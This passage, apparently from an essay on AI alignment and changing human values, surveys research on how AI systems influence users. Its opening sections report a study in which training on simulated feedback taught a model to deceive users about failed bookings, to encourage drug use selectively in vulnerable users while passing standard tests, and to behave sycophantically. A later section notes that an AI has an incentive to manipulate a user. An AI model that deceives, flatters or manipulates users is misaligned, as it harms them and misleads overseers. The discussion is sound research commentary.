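The examples so far show which policies would be optimal, but training might never find them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained Llama to produce more of what these users liked and less of what they disliked. The conversations covered 28 kinds of situation in four groups: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

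Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case. A user who was unsure about trying a cigarette, for example, would enjoy it if he tried it, and would then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead.

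The model could also single out vulnerable users. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The usual safeguards were only partly effective. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but started talking users out of booking.

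Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training will produce harmful influence when users reward it, but not evidence of how often real people do. It is also weak evidence about long horizons, because the main conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse.

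Later studies measured sycophancy in existing models and its effects on real people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects figures from 2025. On one set of medical and mathematical questions, models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases, and in 14.7% they abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. In another study, models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs stated by users 63.7% of the time on average. The paper also describes an experiment in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. They rated the sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to use those models again.

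*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that users preferred and trusted AI that validated them, although the validation could distort their judgment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) surveyed people weekly about a chatbot assigned to them. Its main finding was that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This looks more like a change in preferences than a single shift of opinion does. Someone who finds her friends more tiring has more reason to return to the chatbot, and a developer who measured only her use of it would count the extra use as success.

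*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion that existing models were not sycophantic enough to polarise people's choices. Participants made decisions after conversations with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. They also slightly disliked a version made more sycophantic than usual. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task.

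These findings can fit with the earlier ones if people like some validation but not too much. The paper suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level users prefer. That would limit further increases in sycophancy, but it would also mean that user approval determines its level. An average across participants could also hide a strong effect on a group as small as the 2% in the simulated therapy sessions.

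The studies with real people used existing models, and they support the claim that sycophantic models can change people. Williams and colleagues trained a model with simulated users, and their work supports the claim that training can teach a model to influence users in ways that increase its reward. To connect the two, researchers would need to track people's values as well as their ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) partly does this by comparing four AI personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic, and measuring changes in users' opinions and confidence alongside their approval.

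### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

To apply the model, a developer has to decide what counts as inaction. A news website, for example, has to show its stories in some order. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ranking stories by readers' votes as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If showing the newest stories first counted as inaction, ranking by votes could count as influence. It is hard even to estimate who someone would have become without an assistant she has used every day for years. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution when the baseline is hard to define. But natural evolution is not neutral either, since advertisers and friends would also have influenced the user.

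Considering only reachable cognitive states leaves out some that people care about. Someone might want her assistant to follow the values she would have if she were fully informed and perfectly calm, a state that no policy can produce. Adding such idealised selves would make ParetoUD even stricter, because each would have a veto. The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes people. In practice a system would have to learn all this from imperfect data, but Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's selves would still disagree even if the system had perfect knowledge.

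The table of best policies shows a more basic limit. Under every objective, the system either influences both Bob and Diana or leaves both alone, because the two examples are mathematically identical. Diana's tired self gives nudging −100 and inaction 10, and her energised self gives them 100 and −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only rewards and transitions can produce both results.

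The model may leave out whatever makes the two cases different. Diana might have signed up for the trainer last week and asked it to ignore her excuses, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. A system with a record of this could treat them differently, so the result doesn't rule out every formal specification. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete in this way, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant across all the situations a general assistant meets. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one cognitive state to another, so that Diana could say she wants to become more energetic and Bob could say he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But Bob might be glad of the change once he had been influenced, and the designer would again have to choose between his preferences before and after.

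## Can a rule be fair across people and consistent over time?

A group's combined preferences can shift over time even if nobody in the group changes their mind and no AI system influences them. One cause is that people differ in how patient they are.

### Patient and impatient people

A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a benefit for each period she has to wait for it. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.5, her neighbour's is 0.9, and an assistant makes decisions that affect them both equally. A benefit one period away counts for 0.5 to Alice and 0.9 to her neighbour, and a benefit two periods away counts for 0.25 and 0.81. If the assistant gives them equal weight, its discount weights are the averages, which are 1 for a benefit now, 0.7 for one a period away and 0.53 for one two periods away.

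The assistant can get them a benefit of 10 now or 14 next period. The 14 is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 now, so it takes the 10. If both dates were one period later, the 10 would be worth 7 and the 14 would be worth 7.42, so it would plan to wait. But when that period comes, the choice is again between 10 now and 14 next period, and an assistant that still uses equal weights takes the 10. It drops its plan even though nobody has learned anything new. Alice would always have taken the 10, and her neighbour would always have waited.

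The reversal happens because the group is more patient about the distant future than the near future. Its discount factor is 0.7 between now and the next period, about 0.76 between that period and the one after, and approaches 0.9 further out, where Alice hardly cares what happens. Nocetti, Jouini and Napp (2008) prove more generally that a group's discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit must grow to make up for one period's delay, falls over time and is lower than the average of its members' rates. Here the rates are 100% for Alice and 11% for her neighbour, which average 56%, but the group's rate starts at 43%.

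Experts also disagree about discounting. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, cite a 2001 survey in which the rates economists recommended for long-term public projects averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. A benefit a century away is worth 36% as much as the same benefit today at a rate one standard deviation below the average, but only 0.13% as much at a rate one standard deviation above it.

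### Keeping the rule or keeping the plan

The assistant could reset the weights to be equal in every period. The rule then stays the same over time, but the assistant will keep breaking its own plans.

Alternatively, the assistant could keep using its original weights and discounting. From the starting point, a benefit in period one counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for her neighbour. Dividing each by the total gives them relative weights of about 0.36 and 0.64 in that period. The assistant's discount factor for the next period is then about 0.76, so the 14 is worth 10.6 and the assistant waits, as planned. But Alice's weight keeps shrinking, to 5% after five periods and 0.3% after ten.

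Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Time consistency:** a plan that ranks highest today still ranks highest when the time comes to carry it out.
- **Time invariance:** the rule ranks future options in the same way whenever someone applies it.
- **Stationarity:** at any one date, delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change their order.

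Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Suppose a rule is time consistent and time invariant, and two options are both delayed by a day. Time consistency requires the rule to rank them today as it will tomorrow, when the delay has passed. Time invariance requires tomorrow's ranking to match how the rule would rank them today without the delay. So the delay doesn't change the ranking, which is stationarity. The assistant's preferences fail stationarity, since it prefers 10 to 14 without the extra delay and 14 to 10 with it. It must therefore give up time consistency or time invariance.

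Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a rule satisfying the Pareto condition can be time consistent and independent of past consumption only if each person's utility is additive and the social welfare function is a linear combination of those utilities. For the rule to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv proved that if people differ at all in their time preferences and share one stream of consumption, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial way of aggregating their utility functions is time-inconsistent. They noted in an earlier version, *Collective Time Preferences*, that this holds even if everyone gets the same utility from each period's consumption.

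Millner and Heal reply that the proof assumes time invariance. They consider people whose utilities are discounted sums, and a society that maximises a weighted sum of those utilities. If at least two people with different discount factors always have positive weight, society's preferences are time invariant only if the weights stay fixed. They are time consistent if person i's weight after τ periods is

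wᵢβᵢ^τ / (w₁β₁^τ + … + wₙβₙ^τ)

where wᵢ is her starting weight and βᵢ her discount factor. This is the formula that gave 0.36 and 0.64. Millner and Heal also claimed that no other weights are time consistent. Ma (2023), in a correction with the same title, gives a counterexample, but shows that the claim does hold if everyone's discount rate is different. It can fail, for example, if two people have identical preferences, because a rule could then move weight back and forth between them without affecting any decision. With only Alice and her neighbour, the original claim holds. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, likewise finds that people with different discount factors can have time-consistent collective preferences once stationarity is dropped.

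Voting is no way around the problem. Jackson and Yariv also prove that non-dictatorial voting over streams of consumption leads to intransitive choices. Suppose a third person with a discount factor of 0.7 joins Alice and her neighbour, and they vote on three plans that give everyone the same benefits:

| Plan | Now | Next period | Period after | Value to Alice (0.5) | Value to the third person (0.7) | Value to the neighbour (0.9) |
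|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48 | 0 | 100 | 73 | 97 | 129 |
| Y | 0 | 140 | 0 | 70 | 98 | 126 |
| Z | 27 | 31 | 100 | 67.5 | 97.7 | 135.9 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's cycle again, even though the three people disagree only about how much to discount the future.

People who choose for a group seem to show the same pattern as the assistant. In the experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), three quarters of the participants who acted as social planners gave extra weight to the present, and the researchers classed fewer than 2% as time consistent. Millner and Heal object that the experiments tested only stationarity. The planners chose, for example, between 105 now and 160 next period, and between 105 next period and 160 the period after that, but they never chose again in a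 later period, so the experiments don't show whether they would have kept to their plans.

### Should the patient person win in the end?

Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner who wants to treat them equally gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers on a wild life and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would look only at the future, see that the sisters have equal claims but unequal savings, and move some of Bertha's money to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha.

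The time-consistent planner leaves the money where it is. Millner and Heal show that the shrinking weight on Ada's future is mathematically equivalent to a constant weight on her lifetime utility, including the good years she has already had. The decision looks like favouring Bertha if one considers only the years ahead. Millner and Heal also reinterpret a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The data were inconsistent with preferences that were both time consistent and time invariant, but gave considerable support to weights that shift over time in this way.

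The twins' story is less helpful for an assistant whose decisions affect both people at once. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* separates private consumption, such as the twins' money, from common consumption. Alice can't use up her share of a joint decision early, as Ada could with her half of the money. At the start, Alice may be happy to give up her influence over period ten, because a benefit then is worth only a thousandth as much to her as a present one. But when period ten arrives, she will care about it fully and have almost no say. Whether that is fair depends on how far the present Alice may bind the later one, the same question raised by the Russian nobleman's case.

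For joint decisions without a natural end date, a reasonable compromise is to keep the plan for a fixed term and then reset the weights on a date everyone knows in advance. Some plans would still break at the reset, but an assistant that took the date into account could avoid making plans it wouldn't carry out.

### Weights that follow predictions

Weights can also shift because people hold different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who might share an AI system, such as a couple with a household robot or two countries deciding whether to build a powerful system together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, which between countries may lead to an arms race. Critch therefore looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs and values, meaning that no other policy would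 give one party more expected utility without giving the other less.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Suppose Alice and her neighbour own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and her neighbour is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to her neighbour when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

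Suppose a robot saw the cake and then maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, using the same weights whatever the colour. It could never give both of them an expected utility of 27. If Alice's weight were below one third, her neighbour would always get the whole cake. If it were between one third and two thirds, the robot would always split the cake, and if it were above two thirds, Alice would always get all of it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but however the robot chose between them, one person could expect at most 20.

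In general, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise the following sum at every step:

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂)

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that person 1 gave in advance to what the robot has seen, given its actions, and E₁(U₁) is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and her neighbour's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by the total gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to her neighbour scores 3. If Alice were also right about a second, independent prediction with the same odds, her weight would rise to about 0.99.

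The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Since the robot can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, and every point on its Pareto boundary maximises some weighted sum. That sum equals the expected utility of a single agent who thinks a coin toss decided whether the world works as Alice believes or as her neighbour does. Such an agent does best by updating the probability of each world by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, which gives the formula. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. In 2018 Critch and Russell, with Nishant Desai, built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a small simulated environment.

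The update has the same form as the one for patience, with probabilities in place of discount factors. Suppose Alice discounted the future because she thought there was a 50% chance that each period would be the last, while her neighbour put that chance at 10%. Each time another period arrived, the neighbour's weight would rise because the neighbour had thought it more likely. If their weights started equal, the first update would change them to 0.36 for Alice and 0.64 for her neighbour. In both cases, the weights change because the system keeps to an earlier bargain that it would not make if it started afresh.

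The neighbour might not accept this once he had seen the red cake. He agreed to the policy knowing that he might lose, and it would have given him everything if the cake had been green. But he now gets nothing, and he would do better by demanding half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts are useful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled, and they leave the case where the parties keep some control over the system for later work. A couple could reprogram the robot. A country losing influence over a shared system could have much stronger reasons to leave the agreement.

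One reason not to want the policy is that splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40, while the bet gives 30 whatever the colour. Both people favour the bet only because each expects to win it. This is the spurious unanimity that led Mongin and others to doubt the Pareto condition when beliefs differ. The theorem also assumes that each person knows what the other believes and sees no reason to revise their own view. But two people who respected each other's judgment and were each 90% sure of opposite things would probably both become less certain.

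In a long-lived system, someone who made bad predictions early on would have less weight in every later decision, including those where the predictions didn't matter. Being wrong about the economy is a good reason to discount a person's next economic forecast, but a poor reason to give her less medical care. If the parties want to bet, a limited stake would protect them better than betting their weight in all future decisions.

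### When the group itself changes

Millner and Heal contrast the twins, who are both present throughout, with a country that discovers a large oil deposit. The income will pay for public goods over many generations, and each generation decides how much oil to extract. Some citizens want to spend the income soon and others want to save it. One could instead add up the lifetime utilities of all citizens, whenever they are born, and discount each person's utility from her own birth rather than from the discovery of the oil. Impatient people born a century later would then start out with their full weight in the sum. This rule is time consistent, but it requires today's citizens to set aside their own views about how much future generations matter.

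Millner and Heal think it more likely that the people alive in each period will weigh their own opinions, using the same rule each time. They are describing what countries do, without defending it.

Their sum also takes the list of births as given. This is the fixed-population case, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes as well. In the variable-population case, a policy can affect how many people exist and who they are, as policies on housing, health care or migration do. A rule then has to compare groups of different sizes. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, with 0 for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. With a fixed population the two views always agree, but otherwise they can come apart:

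| Outcome | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 990 people at 1 | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| B | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Parfit used a comparison like this in 1984 to show that some plausible judgments lead to an unwelcome conclusion, and Ng turned the argument into a formal impossibility result in 1989. A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because the same number of people have a higher total welfare and share it equally. If these rankings are transitive, B is better than A. With more people and lower welfare levels, the same argument implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. No transitive ranking can satisfy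 both judgments in every case and avoid it.

The total view implies the conclusion. The average view avoids it by ranking A+ below A, but has an equally bad implication. If ten people live in agony at −100, adding ten more at −80 raises the average to −90, so the average view counts the addition as an improvement. A third approach subtracts a critical level, such as 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. A then scores 950 and B scores −3,000. But adding one person at −50 now lowers the total by 55, while adding a hundred people at 4 lowers it by 100, so this approach ranks creating one miserable person above creating a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

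### Infinitely many generations

If there is no last generation, total utility may be infinite whatever we do, and two modest conditions conflict. Equal treatment requires that swapping the utilities of finitely many generations makes no difference. The strong Pareto condition requires that raising one generation's utility without lowering any other's is an improvement. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function that assigns a number to every infinite stream of utilities can satisfy both conditions, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1.

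The proof compares an uncountable family of streams. It lists the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and matches each one to a generation. For every real number p between 0 and 1, let a(p) be the stream with a 1 for each generation whose rational is below p and a 0 for the rest. Let b(p) be the same stream with one extra generation raised to 1. By the Pareto condition, b(p) scores higher than a(p), leaving a gap between the two scores. For any q above p, infinitely many generations have a 1 in a(q) but a 0 in a(p), so we can move the extra 1 in b(p) to one of them, if it isn't there already, without changing the score. Every generation then does at least as well in a(q) as in the rearranged b(p), and some do better, so a(q) scores higher than b(p). The gaps for different values of p therefore never overlap. Each gap must then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because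 there are more real numbers p than rational numbers.

Dong-Xuan and Bich cite this as one of several results on the conflict between patience and the Pareto condition. The result rules out a numerical score, which is what a reward function provides, but not every ranking, since Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both conditions exist. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can define such a ranking explicitly, so a machine couldn't use one.

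Discounting restores a numerical score but gives up equal treatment of generations. With a factor of 0.9 per generation, the hundredth generation counts for less than a thirty-thousandth as much as the present one. Dong-Xuan and Bich propose considering many discount factors, penalising the less plausible ones, and judging each policy by its least favourable result. An extension of their rule also allows for not discounting at all. The rule handles disagreement about discounting, but they note that it is time-inconsistent, so its plans may not last. A developer could also plan for a very long but finite future, where adding up utilities works, although the best policy may then depend on the chosen end date.

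### People who are easy to satisfy

When a policy affects who will exist, counting everyone creates a further problem. Suppose a planning system is choosing between two designs for a new town, each of which would lead to the birth of a different hundred people. Under the first, the new people would have demanding values and rate their lives at 6, while the hundred people already alive would rate theirs at 7. Under the second, the new people would be content with very little and rate their lives at 9, while those already alive would fall to 5. The first design scores 600 + 700 = 1,300 and the second 900 + 500 = 1,400. The second is better on both the total and average views, although everyone now alive prefers the first.

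The total view creates an even stronger incentive when resources are limited. If a person with demanding values needs 10 units of resources to rate her life at 9 and an easily satisfied person needs 1, then 1,000 units can support a hundred people of the first kind or a thousand of the second. The totals are 900 and 9,000. The system hasn't changed anyone's preferences, and these people wouldn't exist without its choice, so a test for influence incentives that compares how a person's values develop with and without the system would not detect a problem. A critical level of 5 doesn't remove the incentive either, since both kinds of people rate their lives at 9.

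The system could count only the people who will exist whatever it does. It would then choose the first town, by 700 to 500. But it would also ignore serious harm to future people whenever the harmful policy changes who is born, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. The rule is also inconsistent over time. Before the new residents are born, the system would approve a plan to use the last of the town's water on the older residents' gardens twenty years later. By then the new residents would exist whatever the system did, so under the same rule it would count their thirst and cancel the plan.

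## How can better values be told from corrupted ones?

A specification that adopts every change in people's values will accept the results of manipulation. Bob's recommender could make him a conspiracy theorist and then serve the values it had given him. One that adopts no changes would stop people from learning that they had been wrong. In a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, the researcher Nora Ammann treats these as separate risks from AI systems, which may cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. To avoid both, a designer needs a way to tell improvement from corruption.

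### What people would want if they knew more

One well-known proposal is to serve the values people would have after a certain kind of improvement. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, by asking what people would want if they

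- **knew more**, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- **thought faster**, which also covers thinking better;
- **were more the people they wished they were**;
- **had grown up farther together**, so that the prediction includes how people would influence one another.

The third condition covers cases where someone has all the facts. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the plan would horrify him once his hatred had faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

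The AI acts only where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to judge how much to trust a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

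The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

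In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a privileged reward objective whose privileged state nobody has ever been in. It gives a sensible answer for Bob, whose taste for conspiracy theories probably depends on false beliefs. But nobody knows how to compute it, and Yudkowsky describes the procedure only as "something complicated". He also warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to AI, but the developer who chose the procedure would be in much the same position as the politician.

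### Using a person's values about her values

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more explicit method in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. It turns one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. Armstrong wants the result to be adequate, meaning that it isn't disastrous by the person's current values and that their strong values strongly influence it.

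The AI first considers statements the person might accept, such as "I want to keep slim", and estimates a weight w(v) for how strongly she accepts each statement v. It also estimates how far each statement endorses each possible reward R, written e(v, R), which is negative if the statement rejects the reward. The final reward function is a weighted sum of the possible rewards, in which the weight on R is

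max(0, sum over all statements v of w(v) × e(v, R))

Because the minimum is zero, "I'm not worried about my weight" can cancel a wish to be slim but can't create a wish to be fat.

Statements can also endorse or reject other statements, which could lead to circular reasoning. To avoid this, the AI puts the statements in some order and adjusts their weights one at a time, counting only endorsements from earlier statements. No adjusted weight can fall below zero. The AI does this for every possible order and averages the results.

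Suppose Alice accepts "I like burgers" with a weight of 0.6, "I want to be healthy" with 0.5, and "short-term wants matter less" with 0.4. The third statement counts against the first, with an endorsement of −1. It lowers the first statement's weight to 0.2 in the half of the orders where it comes earlier, and the weight stays at 0.6 in the rest. The average is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for health. Without Alice's value about her values, burgers would have counted for more than health.

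The averaging also works when two statements reject each other. For example, "live for the moment" might have a weight of 0.6 and "plan ahead" a weight of 0.4, with each having an endorsement of −1 for the other. One order then gives them 0.6 and 0, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.4, so their averages are 0.4 and 0.2.

People haven't formed a view about everything, so Armstrong also uses the weights they would come to have. His example is someone who has never thought about liposuction. She might oppose it if she first heard it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, and accept it if she first heard that efficient people use it to optimise. Suppose that her weight against liposuction would be 0.8 after the first description and 0 after the second, and that the two are equally likely. The AI uses the average, 0.4. But her actual weight will be either 0.8 or 0, so she will disagree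 with the AI in both cases. If she also wants the AI's reward function to match her own values, the AI has a reason to manipulate her until her weight is 0.4.

The average covers only futures in which the person develops her values "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. Armstrong says that defining these futures is a critical problem he has yet to solve. His method can therefore resolve conflicts between a person's values only once somebody has separated natural development from manipulation.

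Armstrong later expanded the idea into a research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the inferring, while people would supply the assumptions and the method for combining the inferred preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the agenda to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, partly to find out where the procedure fails.

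### Asking people which value is wiser

Another approach is to let people judge improvements themselves. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a version called moral graph elicitation, which begins with an interview. Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what an AI should consider when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the slogan protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it and what that person would pay attention to.

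The chatbot turns her answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may look for a place that is open and allows for intimacy, but only intimacy is a value in this sense. A participant who starts with "follow the Bible" might end up with a card about helping the girl find people she trusts with more life experience.

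The next step is to compare the cards. One value is wiser than another for a person in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. This may be because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers add an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

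They use PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to find the winning value in a context. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, C and E, and D wiser than A. Each judgment is an arrow pointing to the wiser value, so A has three arrows pointing to it and D has one. With the usual setting, each value starts with the same base score, say 1, and passes on 85% of its total to the values above it. A then scores 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02, so D wins. A rare but wise value can therefore win, but a single mistaken arrow can also decide the result.

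Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The final graph had 85 distinct values, 100 arrows and one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Participants were judging only the position of their own value, though later summaries sometimes describe this result as approval of the whole graph.

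Some evidence also suggested that the method picks up relevant experience. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". Its PageRank position rose to the top as more judgments came in, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This is one value in one scenario, so it is a promising sign at most.

The trial can't show that the winning values are better, because it measured only what participants thought of them. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A useful check would be to write equally persuasive stories for the reverse changes. If participants approved of those too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing. The near-absence of cycles is weak evidence of agreement, because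 the arrows connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values. All the participants were American, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could judge how such a model would behave.

### Giving reasons for a change

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places the moral graph among what it calls thick models of value. These models restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed without specifying what people say. For example, a model might accept only criteria that are part of living well, or only values that people have used in real moral situations.

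A thick model of values might also require a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an old one. The new value could correct an error or omission, or resolve a conflict. For example, respect for the listener can explain when honesty should come before tact. A preference ranking cannot record such explanations, so it represents moral progress and the effects of addiction in the same way. Edelman and colleagues hope that thick models will separate changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

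Requiring reasons makes a claimed improvement easier to inspect, but a manipulator can give reasons too. Someone recruiting for a cult will say that its teachings reveal what was missing from the recruit's old life, and that reason has the required form. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and their open questions include how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation.

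### Setting conditions on the path

*Constructive Alignment* spells out its limits on influence as five conditions on the path a person's preferences take. It divides preferences into four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and gives formulas for the first four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep the total conflict between layers, added up over time, below a limit |
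| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's dissatisfaction with the whole path, judged at the end, below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to what they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences |
| Empowerment | When her preferences are uncertain, keep more of her options open |

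The fourth condition can distinguish Bob from Diana, whose cases looked identical when the model contained only rewards and transitions. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while encouragement to exercise need not give Diana any. Representing beliefs separately from preferences makes this distinction possible. But the condition doesn't help when a change involves no factual error.

Reflective endorsement provides less protection, because the final self does the judging, as it does under the final reward objective. The paper mentions requiring endorsement over a longer period as an alternative. Either way, the system must also meet the other conditions.

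Bounded influence is harder to apply than it looks. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline policy. The condition is

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose an AI tutor increases Alice's interest in music by 0.1 in the first week, the change lasts, and her interest wouldn't have changed under the baseline. This uses up 0.1 of the budget every week, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 weeks, even though her preferences haven't changed since the first week. The second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but the formula limits only the distance from the baseline. With δ at 0.3, it allows a sudden jump of 0.3 but not four gradual steps of 0.1.

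A different baseline can solve the tutor's problem. The paper suggests that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, so an AI tutor that had the same effect on Alice would use up none of the budget. But somebody has to choose the baseline, as in the model by Carroll and colleagues. If the baseline is inaction, the condition could protect an addiction or a prejudice that the person would have kept without the AI.

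Ammann also judges a change by the process that produced it. On her account, much depends on whether the person changing can direct the process, for example by questioning it and turning back. This fits what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which someone works to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully have, such as by taking a class to learn to love classical music. By this standard, it was wrong for a recommender to change Bob's values without his noticing, even if his new values were harmless. The standard is less clear for children, since parents and teachers shape their values before children can direct much of the change themselves.

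### When the order of arguments matters

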